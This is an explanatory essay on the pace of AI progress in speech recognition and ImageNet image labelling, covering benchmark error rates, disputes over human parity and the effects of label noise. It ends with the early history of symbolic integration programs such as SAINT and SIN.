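In 1995, a good hidden Markov model system got 43% of the words wrong. Saon and colleagues report that the error rate later fell to 19.3% for Cambridge University in 2000, 15.2% for IBM in 2004 and 8.0% for IBM in 2015. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports further drops to 6.6% for IBM, 5.8% for Microsoft in 2016 and 5.5% for IBM in 2017. The best published result by early 2022 was 4.3%, according to *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues,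 2022).

| Period | Word error rate | Fall per year, in points | Proportional fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 43% to 19.3% | 4.7 | 15% |
| 2000–2015 | 19.3% to 8.0% | 0.8 | 6% |
| 2015–2017 | 8.0% to 5.5% | 1.3 | 17% |
| 2017–2022 | 5.5% to 4.3% | 0.2 | 5% |

The error rate has fallen far more slowly since 2000 than it did in the 1990s, measured in percentage points. Proportionally, progress was fast, then slow, then fast from 2015 to 2017, then slow again. Progress in 2015–2017 was hardly faster than in the late 1990s, though a reader who saw only the middle two rows would see the pace nearly triple and could reasonably credit deep learning. From 1995 to 2017, the error rate fell by about 9% a year, which halves it every seven or eight years.

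The apparent trend depends largely on where the series is divided. If it is split at 2004, the error rate falls by 11% a year before that date and 8% a year from then to 2017, so progress appears to slow down. The starting point is also uncertain, because the 43% error rate comes from one high-performance system of 1995, which was not necessarily the best.

The test sets also differ. IBM scored its 2004 system on that year's official evaluation, which used different conversations from the usual Switchboard test. In 2017 it ran newer networks on both tests, and one that got 7.2% of the words wrong on the Switchboard test got 10.1% wrong on the 2004 conversations. If the 2004 system's error rate differed between the tests by the same ratio, its 15.2% corresponds to about 11% on the Switchboard test. The error rate would then have fallen by 13% a year from 2000 to 2004 and by only 3% a year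 from 2004 to 2015. This conversion is rough, since the recordings that are hard for a neural network may not be the ones that were hard for a 2004 system. But it suggests that the slow period began around 2004, when the methods of the time had matured. The government evaluations of telephone speech also ended around then, so fewer people may have been working on the problem.

Mistakes in the reference transcripts and the scoring distort the most recent results more than the early ones. Faria and colleagues, who worked at a speech recognition company, had a professional linguist correct the Switchboard transcripts and stopped the scoring software from splitting every contraction ("I'm") into separate words. These corrections lowered the error rates of all six systems they tested by 1.7 to 2.4 percentage points, whether a system had started at 4% or at 12%. A roughly constant correction matters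 much more when a system gets 5% of words wrong than when it gets 43% wrong. If 1.7 points of every score in the table are spurious, the error rate fell by 7% a year rather than 6% from 2000 to 2015, and by 22% a year rather than 17% from 2015 to 2017.

Speech recognition did improve in a burst in the mid-2010s, and tests on other recordings also support this. Researchers had tuned their systems on the same two hours of speech for years, so some of the gain might have come from fitting that test. IBM therefore also ran its 2017 networks on four sets of conversations that researchers hadn't used for more than a decade. Successive improvements to one type of network cut its error rate by 10% on the usual test and by 8–12% on the other four.

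Part of the burst of progress came from using more training data and more networks. When IBM trained the same network on about 2,000 hours of speech instead of 300, its error rate fell from 11.4% to 9.2%. Teams also combined the outputs of several networks. Microsoft's separate 2016 systems had error rates between 6.4% and 7.7%, and the combination reached 5.8%. Going from one network to a dozen is a one-time gain, which may be one reason the pace didn't last.

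Researchers already disagreed at the start of the series about whether small steps would be enough. Levinson (1995), in *Speech recognition technology*, introduced two papers which held that machines made about ten times as many errors as people and that gradual improvement would close the gap. He disagreed and called for a revolution in thinking. The 2004 result came from the same general method as the 43%, which shows how far gradual improvement could go. Neural networks then became a component of the old design and later replaced it. It is debatable whether this was the revolution Levinson called for, but error rates fell to human levels only with neural networks.

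### The dispute over human parity

For almost twenty years, researchers took the human error rate on Switchboard to be about 4%. The figure comes from a 1997 paper by Richard Lippmann, who also put the human rate on newspaper articles read aloud at about 1%. Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft found that Lippmann had attributed the 4% to a personal communication, so they measured the rate themselves.

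One week, Microsoft added the test conversations to the recordings it regularly sent to a transcription company, without saying that they were a test. As usual, one professional typed each transcript and a second corrected it. They got 5.9% of the words wrong on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, a companion test of about the same size in which friends and relatives talk about anything they like. Microsoft's system got 5.8% and 11.0% wrong, and the company announced that it had reached human parity.

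The difference between error rates of 5.8% and 5.9% is about 21 words in 21,400. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017), a follow-up from Microsoft, confirmed that the difference between the human and machine results was not statistically significant. It was therefore fair to say that the system tied with ordinary paid transcribers, but not that it slightly beat them, as the original paper claimed.

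IBM suspected that Microsoft's transcribers could have done better, so it asked its transcription supplier, Appen, to repeat the exercise with transcribers chosen for their good past work, who knew about the experiment and had studied the official transcription rules. Three transcribed everything independently, and a fourth checked each version. Transcribing each hour of speech took 12 to 14 hours, and checking it took almost two more. The best transcript had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, compared with 5.5% and 10.3% for IBM's system. Saon and colleagues concluded that parity was within reach on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome.

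The two human error rates for CallHome, Microsoft's 11.3% and IBM's 6.8%, are further apart than the two machine error rates. Stolcke and Droppo learned from IBM that its transcribers could listen to whole conversations, which would help them get used to a voice and work out names. Microsoft's transcribers received short separate clips, the same material as the machine, so its comparison was more even. It also used the service a business would buy. IBM's figure is closer to what a careful person can do with a phone call, and it is the better baseline for judging whether machines follow conversation as well as people. But it isn't the limit of human accuracy, since, as Stolcke and Droppo point out, one could hire more transcribers or let them discuss difficult passages.

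IBM also found a flaw in the test. Of the 40 people in the Switchboard test, 36 also speak in the recordings that laboratories use for training, and IBM's researchers thought that their models were good at memorising voices. When Stolcke and Droppo checked the other four speakers, Microsoft's system had an average error rate of 7.5%, against 5.9% for the familiar voices. But human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the voices, did worse by almost the same amount, at 7.7% against 6.0%, so these four people seem to be harder to understand. Four speakers are too few to rule out a small advantage from memorised voices, but the results make a large one unlikely.

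Humans and the machine also tended to fail on the same speakers and the same short words. At a speech technology conference, Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors a correct transcript next to a human and a machine attempt and asked which attempt was the machine's. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is hardly better than guessing. But the machine often confused "uh", which speakers use to show they haven't finished, with "uh-huh", which listeners use to encourage a speaker to carry on. People rarely mix these up, presumably because they mean opposite things.

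By 2022, IBM's latest research system had a clear lead over commercial human transcription services on Switchboard. Using corrected reference transcripts and more lenient rules for sounds like "uh-huh", Faria and colleagues measured error rates of 2.3% for the system and 4.3% and 4.8% for the two best of four services. The linguist who corrected the reference transcripts had seen the human transcripts but none of the machine ones, so any bias in the corrections favoured the humans. The system also had advantages, including familiar voices and settings that IBM had tuned on the test itself, but these probably don't explain a lead of two percentage points, or more than 400 words. Nobody gave IBM's own four careful transcribers the same corrected test.

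### Clean speech

On speeches, audiobooks and other clear recordings, the best systems now make so few errors that the errors are hard to measure with current tests. The Open ASR (automatic speech recognition) Leaderboard, a public ranking that the company Hugging Face runs with several partners, compared 86 systems in March 2026. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports an average error rate of 2.67% for the best system on speech that was mostly read aloud in German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. On short English recordings, which mix audiobooks and parliamentary speeches with harder material such as meetings, the lowest average error rate was 5.42%.

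The English ranking gives a rough rate of progress. Whisper large-v3, from late 2023, has an average error rate of 7.44%, and the March 2026 leader, Cohere Labs Transcribe, has 5.42%, a fall of about 13% a year. If we start from NVIDIA's Canary 1B, which came out a few months after Whisper large-v3 and scores 6.50%, the fall is about 8% a year. Both rates are higher than the 5% a year on Switchboard between 2017 and 2022, so progress seems to have sped up modestly.

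There is good reason to distrust benchmark scores. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, August 2026), a study by the voice technology company Hume AI, tested whether models had learned the quirks of particular benchmarks. It used VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament recordings whose answer key contains many mistakes. For instance, the key often omits "thank you, Mr President" when a speaker audibly says it. The researchers had four models transcribe the recordings and marked the places where all four agreed but the key differed. A comparison with human corrections confirmed that the key was wrong in 93% of these places. About 3% of the words in the key were wrong.

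A model that transcribes only what is in the audio should rarely reproduce those mistakes. The six models with the lowest error rates, between 5.4% and 5.8%, reproduced 18–30% of them. No model with an error rate of 6.5% or more reproduced more than 10%. When a generic synthetic voice read the same sentences, many of the models reproduced far fewer mistakes, so they could evidently recognize the words. Something in the sound of the original recordings led them to reproduce the benchmark's mistakes.

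If 3% of the words in the answer key are wrong, a model that copies 18–30% of the mistakes would improve its score by about 0.5 to 0.9 points, and one that copies 10% would gain about 0.3. The gap between the six leaders and the rest starts at 0.7 points, so copied mistakes could account for a good part of it. Lebryk and colleagues couldn't tell how the models came to copy the mistakes. The overlap in speakers between the training and test recordings doesn't explain it, since the models copied mistakes just as often for speakers who appear only in the test. Hume competes with some of the companies whose models it tested, but it has published its code.

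Even without copied mistakes, small differences on the leaderboard mean little. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared every pair among the leaderboard's top 20 systems in October 2025 and found a statistically significant difference in only about 9% of them. In 46% of the pairs, the system with the better average failed at least one of three simple checks, such as winning on more than 60% of the datasets. The English ranking uses only eight datasets, so a significance test will miss many real differences, but having so few datasets is also a reason not to read a trend into a few tenths of a point.

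We can no longer tell from error rates on clean speech whether progress has sped up. Label noise alone makes any score below about 3% on VoxPopuli meaningless. In May 2026 Hugging Face added private recordings to its leaderboard to make tuning to a benchmark harder, and a few years of results on those recordings may show whether progress has sped up.

### Hard speech

IBM's error rate on the same CallHome recordings fell from 14.1% in 2015 to 10.3% in 2017, or by about 15% a year, nearly as fast as on Switchboard. The rapid improvement of the mid-2010s therefore extended to informal conversation. But IBM's 2017 system only did about as well on CallHome as its predecessor had done on Switchboard before the 2015 record, so results on CallHome, the harder test, were a few years behind those on Switchboard.

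Interviews with elderly people about their lives are harder still to transcribe, because the speakers often have strong accents, become emotional and wander from the point. *Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews* (Gref, Matthiesen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the group's best system had an error rate of 15.6% on recent, clean recordings and 23.9% on older, noisier ones. The same group had reached 25.2% on the older collection in 2020, so the error rate fell by less than 3% a year in relative terms.

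To estimate the human error rate, the researchers had three historians separately correct the same machine transcript. The historians' versions differed from one another on about 8.7% of the words. People who start from the same draft tend to leave the same mistakes in it, so three transcripts typed from scratch would probably have differed more. The gap between people and machines is therefore somewhat smaller than it looks, but this is hardly enough to close it on noisy recordings, where the machine's error rate was almost three times the human rate.

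The German system learned mainly from 1,345 hours of broadcasts, and models trained on hundreds of times as much audio have appeared since. In March 2026, the best word error rate on the Open ASR Leaderboard's long English recordings, which include company earnings calls and interviews with speakers of African American English, was 7.32%. This is not comparable with the German figures, but it would have been remarkable for such material ten years earlier, when 14% on CallHome was a record. Recognition of hard speech has clearly improved a great deal, but as with staff scheduling, and unlike chess, no single test covers enough years to show whether it is improving faster than before.

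### Useful work

The 1971 ARPA target counted errors in meaning, but most later tests have counted errors in words. *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* (1989), a Bell Labs paper, distinguishes transcription from understanding. Transcription turns speech into text without regard for its meaning, while understanding turns it into the right action, such as answering a question or carrying out a command. The paper calls the uses of pure transcription rather artificial.

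That judgement now looks wrong, since people use speech recognition every day to dictate messages and caption videos. For plain transcripts, machines also match people at a lower price. In early 2022, Microsoft's commercial service had an error rate of 4.5% on the corrected Switchboard test and cost about 3 cents a minute. The two best human services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8% and cost $2.75 and $1.25 a minute respectively, at least 40 times as much.

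Machines do much worse when other software has to act on the transcript. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, September 2026) tests this with 300 English recordings, in which 85 people read out workplace messages. The messages contain 1,482 values that have to be exactly right, such as order numbers, doses, web addresses and computer commands. A system passes a recording only if every value in it can be recovered from the transcript. Writing a phone number as "two one two, five five five", without its hyphens, passes, but writing "micrograms" for "milligrams" fails.

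The best of 19 systems recovered 91.8% of the values, but it recovered every value in only 68.7% of the recordings. Most of the drop occurs because, as with faultless sentences, a single error is enough to spoil the whole recording. Each recording has about five values, and if each had an independent 91.8% chance of being recovered, all five would be recovered about 65% of the time. The errors also cluster in a few kinds of value. Across all the systems, 94% of numbers, dates, amounts and measurements were recovered correctly, but the typical system recovered only 47% of web addresses and 52% of commands, where one missing dot or dash makes the value wrong.

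Word error rate was a poor guide to how many recordings a system passed. The system with the lowest word error rate, 4.3%, passed only 50.3% of the recordings, while the winner had a word error rate of 5.9%. Across the 19 systems, the correlation between word error rate and the share of recordings passed was −0.22, where −1 would mean that the two measures ranked the systems identically. In the first version of the paper, which had 12 systems and a scoring method that penalised differences in format, the correlation was −0.73. The researchers then added seven systems and changed the scoring, and it isn't clear how much each change weakened the correlation. The estimate is also very uncertain with only 19 systems. By the usual approximation, −0.22 is compatible with no relation and with a moderately strong one of about −0.6. The comparison of individual systems is firmer evidence, because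 a buyer who chose by word error rate alone would have got a system that failed about half the recordings.

The recordings contain far more awkward values than ordinary office speech, so 68.7% is not an estimate of how often voice software works in practice, but it does show how much improvement a demanding user still needs. To pass 95% of these recordings, a system would have to recover about 99% of the values, cutting the share it misses from 8.2% to about 1%, or three halvings. That would take about 22 years at the average pace of improvement on Switchboard from 1995 to 2017, and about 11 years at the 2015–2017 pace. Baumgartner and colleagues recommend a quicker solution for software designers, which is to have the software read the web address back to the speaker and ask whether it is right.

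## How fast has image labelling improved?

Image labelling has a neater record than speech recognition, because many of the leading groups entered the same contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, which ran from 2010 to 2017. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.2 million photographs, each with one label from a list of 1,000 categories, and then labelled new photographs whose correct labels the organisers held back. The photographs came from Flickr and search engines, and workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk checked the labels. The categories include restaurants, velvet, water bottles and about 120 breeds of dog.

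Many of the photographs show several things but have only one label, so the organisers scored entrants by top-5 error, which allows five guesses per photograph. In ImageNet's 2015 results, one team's set of networks had an error rate of 7.1% with five guesses and 23.9% with one.

### From designed features to learned ones

The winners in 2010 and 2011 relied on features that people had designed. Their programs cut a photograph into many small patches and described each patch with a fixed formula. The most common formula, SIFT, records the directions in which brightness changes across the patch, so a piece of picket fence gets a different description from a piece of lawn. The programs then combined these descriptions into one long list of numbers for the whole photograph, and a classifier learned from the labelled examples how to weigh those numbers to separate each category from the rest.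 The classifier couldn't use any detail that the formula discarded, such as the shade of a bird's feathers, no matter how many labelled examples it learned from.

A convolutional network learns the features as well. It slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image, and each filter responds strongly wherever the pixels match its pattern. Filters in the first layer usually learn to respond to edges and patches of colour. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, such as an eye or a wheel, and the last layer gives each category a score. During training, the program compares the scores with the correct label and slightly adjusts the numbers in every layer to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection of photographs.

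Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, now called AlexNet, in the 2012 ImageNet challenge. It had 60 million adjustable numbers. They trained it on graphics processors, which do many small calculations at once, and randomly switched off parts of the network during training so that it wouldn't depend too heavily on any of them. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, call 2012 a turning point. By 2014, almost every team used convolutional networks.

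AlexNet could only choose from the 1,000 categories it had learned. Image-text models, such as OpenAI's CLIP from 2021 and Google's later SigLIP, removed this limit. Each has one network for images and one for text, trained on pictures and captions from the web. Training moves the numbers that represent a picture closer to those for its caption and further from those for other captions. To label a picture, the user types any list of labels, and the model picks the one whose numbers are closest to the picture's. Users can therefore add a category by typing a few words instead of collecting hundreds of labelled photographs.

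### Was 2012 a break in the trend?

The table gives each year's best result among teams that used only the training photographs provided. The error rates up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and those for 2015 and 2016 come from ImageNet's results pages. The 2017 rate and the numbers of entries come from *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017).

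| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in points | Proportional fall | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2% | – | – | 35 |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% | 15 |
| 2012 | Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% | 29 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% | 81 |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% | 123 |
| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | 3.57% | 3.1 | 46% | 157 |
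| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 0.6 | 16% | 172 |
| 2017 | Momenta and Oxford (SENet) | 2.25% | 0.7 | 25% | 115 |

Over the seven years, the error rate fell by an average of 30% a year, halving about every two years. On Switchboard, a speech recognition test that uses telephone conversations, halving the error rate took seven or eight years.

AlexNet's gain was by far the largest in percentage points, but the error rate fell by a larger proportion in 2014 and 2015. One could even argue that nothing unusual happened in 2012. If the error rate had started at 28.2% in 2010 and fallen by exactly 30% every year, it would have reached 13.8% in 2012, lower than AlexNet's 16.4%. On this reading, AlexNet only partly made up for slow progress in 2011.

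The other entries in 2012 are strong evidence against this reading. The runner-up to AlexNet, a University of Tokyo team that used designed features, had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the winner's the year before. Xerox, the 2011 winner, entered again with the French institute INRIA and had an error rate of 27.1%. The organisers had changed 90 of the categories, so the two years aren't exactly comparable, but the best systems with designed features had evidently stopped improving. Weaker ones were still catching up. The Tokyo team's error rate had been 44.6% in 2010 and 36.0% in 2011.

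Progress accelerated in 2012 and stayed fast for three more contests. It then slowed, though it remained faster than before 2012. The winning error rate fell by 9% in the year before AlexNet's entry, by an average of 39% a year from 2011 to 2015, and by 21% a year from 2015 to 2017. At the pace before AlexNet, it would not have reached 2.25% until about 2038.

This argument is weakest for the period before 2012, because it relies on a single interval, between the first two contests. The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in that interval, and the number of entries fell by more than half, so progress in 2011 may have been unusually slow. The 2015 contest also had more than five times as many entries as the 2012 contest, so some of the faster progress came from more people working on the problem. Most of them presumably joined because AlexNet had shown that the method worked.

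By 2015 the best systems in the contest were nearly tied. AlexNet had beaten the runner-up by 9.8 percentage points, but Microsoft won in 2015 by about 0.01 points, and the margin in 2016 was 0.04 points. The classification contest ended in 2017.

### The human error rate of 5%

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) says that a trained human has an error rate of about 5% on this task and that ResNet was the first system to do better. The human figure comes from an experiment in which Russakovsky and colleagues tested two people.

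Both people worked with a web page that showed a photograph next to the list of 1,000 categories, with thirteen example pictures for each. The first person practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, at about one a minute. That person's error rate was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same photographs. The second practised on only 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. The often-quoted human error rate of 5% is therefore one person's score. If the second person's score had become the standard, machines would have reached human level in 2013.

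About 37% of the first person's errors were confusions between similar categories, mostly of animals, and in another 24% the person hadn't realised that the right category was on the list. Many of the mistakes therefore had little to do with eyesight. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem or a quill in someone's hand, and the first person made no errors of this kind. GoogLeNet also had trouble with filtered photos, sketches and plush toys.

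*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error rate of 4.94% and claimed to be the first published result to surpass humans. But the human error rate of 5.1% came from one person labelling 1,500 photographs, and a score based on that many can be off by about one percentage point either way through chance, so the two results are effectively tied. ResNet's 3.57%, later the same year, was low enough to be a real improvement on that person's score. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* also warned that its result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

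Two people together might have done much better than either one. Both had labelled 204 of the photographs, and at least one of them was right on all but five (2.4%), while GoogLeNet got 4.9% of the 204 wrong. The 2.4% figure is optimistic, because in practice someone would have to choose between the two people's answers when they differed. It is also based on just those five errors, and two of the five photographs had incorrect labels.

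### Where the gains became small

Once top-5 error was close to zero, researchers compared systems by top-1 accuracy, which counts only the best guess. AlexNet scored 58% and VGG16, an Oxford network from 2014, scored 71%, according to *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019). In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues tested ten newer models on the benchmark's public validation photographs. EfficientNet-L2, from 2019, scored 89.8%, and the best model, EVA-02, from 2023, scored 91.3%.

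The share of wrong answers fell by 17% a year from AlexNet to VGG16 and about 19% a year from VGG16 to EfficientNet-L2, but only about 4% a year from EfficientNet-L2 to EVA-02. The 19% figure is slightly too high because Volkov and colleagues left out photographs that show nothing on the list and accepted equivalent names such as "laptop" and "notebook computer". This doesn't affect the slowdown after 2019, since they scored both newer models the same way. EVA-02 also seems to have kept its lead for three years. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues still describe it as the best-performing model on the benchmark in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026).

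There is good evidence that image labelling really improved up to 2019, and that researchers had not just tuned their systems to one set of test photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing models on new photographs, collected with a procedure as close as possible to the original one. Accuracy dropped significantly, but the models kept almost exactly the same order, and each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new one. Later models therefore lost less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas tuning to the old photographs should have made them lose more. The paper came out just before the slow period began, so it doesn't cover that period.

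Label noise is a better explanation for the slowdown. Estimates of how many ImageNet labels are wrong vary widely. Russakovsky and colleagues found about five errors in 1,500 photographs, or 0.3%. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) puts the error rate in the validation set at about 20%. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, only some of which contain images. For that estimate, an algorithm flagged suspicious labels and people checked them. Correcting these labels didn't change how the models ranked.

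The estimates differ partly because people disagree about what a wrong label is, and partly because finding mistakes takes a lot of work. Untrained workers can't keep 1,000 categories in mind, so for *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), researchers first narrowed the choice to a few likely labels for each of 10,000 photographs, then asked workers to pick one for every distinct object. Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators, gave each groups of related categories, and had them go through all 50,000 validation photographs.

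They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. In roughly a third of these cases, the photograph shows nothing from the list. Other mistakes are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled as a pier, and a few took research to identify. One photograph was labelled as a Saharan viper, but a reverse image search traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and the snake turned out to be a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost the same. A third of the photographs also show objects from more than one category, so even a correct label may be an arbitrary choice among several.

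Wrong labels limit the score an accurate system can get. Volkov and colleagues removed the photographs with nothing to label and tested the models on the remaining 48,114, of which 4,150 had a wrong original label. A system that always named something in the picture would therefore match the original labels at most 91.4% of the time. EVA-02 scored 91.3%, even though it got 8.6% wrong on the corrected labels. It can only have scored that high by matching many of the wrong labels, and the figures imply that it did so on at least a third of the mislabelled photographs.

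This resembles the speech models that reproduced mistakes in the European Parliament transcripts, and the cause may be similar. The organisers labelled the training and test photographs by the same process, so a system can learn the wrong name that annotators usually gave a certain kind of snake. Some matches may also occur because a snake that was hard for annotators to identify is hard for a network too. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) had already reported signs of this problem after relabelling the validation photographs. Higher scores on the old labels had become less closely tied to higher scores on the new ones, and the best models' answers agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did.

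About two thirds of EVA-02's errors on the corrected labels are on photographs whose original label was wrong. On the other photographs, its error rate is only about 3%. These are probably easier, but they leave little room for a better system to score higher. As with clean speech, we can't tell from the scores whether systems stopped getting better at labelling after 2019 or the benchmark stopped measuring their improvement.

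The newer tests built on ImageNet also have wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues took photographs on which two very different models agreed and checked how often the label differed from the models' answer. It differed for 4.7% of these photographs in the relabelled ImageNet and 11.2% in the test set collected in 2019. From this they infer that at least 436 of the 2019 set's 10,000 photographs are mislabelled. If so, wrong labels account for some of the drop in accuracy that the 2019 study reported. But the estimate assumes that the models are equally reliable on both sets, which the 2019 study questioned.

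### Less computing for the same result

Accuracy scores have a ceiling, but the computing needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy can keep falling long after scores have stopped rising. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* tracked the computing needed to train a network from scratch to AlexNet's accuracy. Training took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Hardware improving at the traditional rate of Moore's law would have made the same training 11 times cheaper, so the two together would have cut the cost almost 500-fold.

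Later networks took less computation to train because they needed fewer calculations per photograph and fewer passes through the training set. AlexNet's long training somewhat exaggerates the reduction. If the Toronto team had stopped after 62 passes, the reduction would have been thirtyfold, which means efficiency doubled about every 17 months. The researchers describe the gains as surprisingly regular, so by this measure methods improved at a steady rate even while progress in reducing the contest's error rate sped up and then slowed down. However, the series starts with AlexNet, so we can't tell from it whether earlier methods had improved more slowly.

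Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to ImageNet results, with accuracy depending on computing, data and the date. They estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given accuracy every nine months. Their 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months, so the estimate is compatible with the 16-month figure and doesn't establish that progress sped up. Their estimate also draws on results at many levels of accuracy, while the 16-month figure is only for AlexNet's level.

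Erdil and Besiroglu then divided the credit for better results among methods, computing and data. In chess, the share due to hardware depends on whether one changes the computer or the program first. They handled this problem with Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order. By this measure, better methods mattered about as much as more computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a similar study of text, gives their ranges as 25–70% for methods, 30–55% for computing and 10–30% for data. Averaging produces a single answer, but many of the gains needed several of these factors at once.

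### General-purpose models

Specialised networks still label ImageNet photographs better than general-purpose models. In August 2026 Volkov and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 72.5% on the original labels and 77.6% on the corrected ones, compared with 91.3% and 91.4% for EVA-02. The largest version of SigLIP 2, an image-text model, scored 89.0% on the corrected labels. The corrections raised the scores of general-purpose models by five or six points but barely changed EVA-02's, which would be expected if EVA-02, unlike the general-purpose models, had learned the benchmark's mistakes.

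A general-purpose model's score also depends on how researchers ask the question. Kisel and colleagues found that LLaVA-OneVision, a freely available model, scored 43% on the original labels when it had to copy a name from the full list, but 62% when it answered in its own words and software matched the answer to the nearest category. Multiple-choice tests with four options make models look much better than they are when the wrong answers are random. Replacing those answers with categories easily confused with the correct one lowers accuracy by 10–15%. These differences in testing are one reason earlier studies disagreed about whether general-purpose models were far behind specialised ones or level with image-text models.

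General-purpose models show little sign so far of getting better at this task quickly. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 82.4% on Kisel and colleagues' corrected labels, higher than GPT-5.4's score in the later study. The earlier study covered only 625 categories, without most of the difficult wildlife, and the prompts may have differed too. But Qwen3-VL, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored about 77% in both studies, so the later test can't have been much harder for every model. Two models in two tests are too few to establish a trend, but they give some reason to doubt that each new general-purpose model will improve at every narrow task.

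General-purpose models are already useful to the people who make the labels. Kisel and colleagues had their annotators recheck photographs that GPT-4o had labelled differently, without telling them which suggestions came from the model. In about half of these cases, the annotators adopted the model's answer or added it to their own. The model was therefore about as reliable as a trained annotator on disputed photographs, though the annotators judging it had already labelled those photographs themselves.

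Even so, when a photograph contains only one kind of object from the list, GPT-5.4 names it wrongly 22% of the time. Some of these objects are obscure species, but all ten models also did worse on toys, drawings and other imitations than on photographs with one kind of object in general. GoogLeNet had the same trouble twelve years earlier. GPT-5.4's accuracy was only about 2 points lower on these imitations, compared with almost 10 for EfficientNetV2, a specialised network. General-purpose models also do better when the object has writing on it, because they can read the words, while EfficientNetV2 does worse.

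The specialised networks' lead depends on seeing whole photographs like the ones they learned from. Volkov and colleagues showed the models only the labelled objects, cut out of their photographs. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91% to 58%. Google's general-purpose Gemma 4, which had been 16 points behind on whole photographs, scored 60%.

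## How does a capability stop being called AI and become ordinary engineering?

In May 2013, about seven months after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, Google added a similar network to its photo search. Users could type "sunset" and find pictures that nobody had tagged. Most AI capabilities took decades to go from the laboratory to a feature people use without thinking about it. Symbolic integration, reading print and constraint solving have histories long enough to show what happens to the software and its name during that time.

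### From freshman calculus to computer algebra

Integration reverses differentiation, so it can turn a formula for a car's speed into a formula for the distance covered. Differentiation follows fixed rules, but students learn integration as a collection of tricks, and in 1961 choosing the right one seemed to need intelligence. That year James Slagle, a doctoral student at MIT, finished SAINT, a program that could choose the right trick.

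SAINT first compared a problem with 26 standard forms whose answers it knew. If none matched, it tried 18 kinds of transformation. Some of these never do any harm, such as moving a constant outside the integral. Others were informed guesses, which AI researchers call heuristics. According to extracts from Slagle's paper on hopl.info, a website about the history of programming languages, the most successful guess was to replace part of the expression with a single letter if its derivative cancels another part. For example:

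∫ *x* sin(*x*²) d*x*, with *u* = *x*², becomes ½ ∫ sin *u* d*u* = −½ cos(*x*²) + constant

The derivative of *x*² is 2*x*, which cancels the loose *x* and leaves a standard form. SAINT often had several guesses to choose from, so it kept track of unfinished problems, worked on the one that looked easiest and went back when it got stuck. Slagle's *A Heuristic Program that Solves Symbolic Integration Problems in Freshman Calculus* reported that it solved 52 of 54 problems from MIT in an average of two minutes each, about the level of a good first-year student.

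Joel Moses, who came to MIT soon afterwards, replaced most of the searching with knowledge of which method suits which expression. A memo by Moses describes a program that solved all but two of the problems SAINT had solved, 100 to 1,000 times faster. His 1967 thesis, *Symbolic Integration*, describes a fuller version called SIN, which could handle problems nearly as hard as those in the larger printed tables of integrals. SIN tried a quick guess first, then picked a specialised method based on the form of the expression, and used slower general methods only if both failed. According to MIT lecture slides, the first guess was almost always correct. All the major algebra systems still follow this three-stage design, according to *Symbolic Integration* in the documentation for Maxima, a free algebra program.

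In the late 1960s, the mathematician Robert Risch removed much of the remaining guesswork with a procedure for integrating expressions built from ordinary algebra, exponentials and logarithms. It either finds an integral of the same kind or proves that none exists. For example, it can prove that the bell curve, *e* to the power −*x*², has no such integral, where SAINT could only have stopped without an answer. The procedure is slow and complicated, and programmers needed years to extend it and make it practical. Geddes's *Algorithms for Indefinite and Definite Integration in Maple* describes this work for one commercial system. Daniel Richardson proved that no program can always give the answer for a somewhat broader class of functions.

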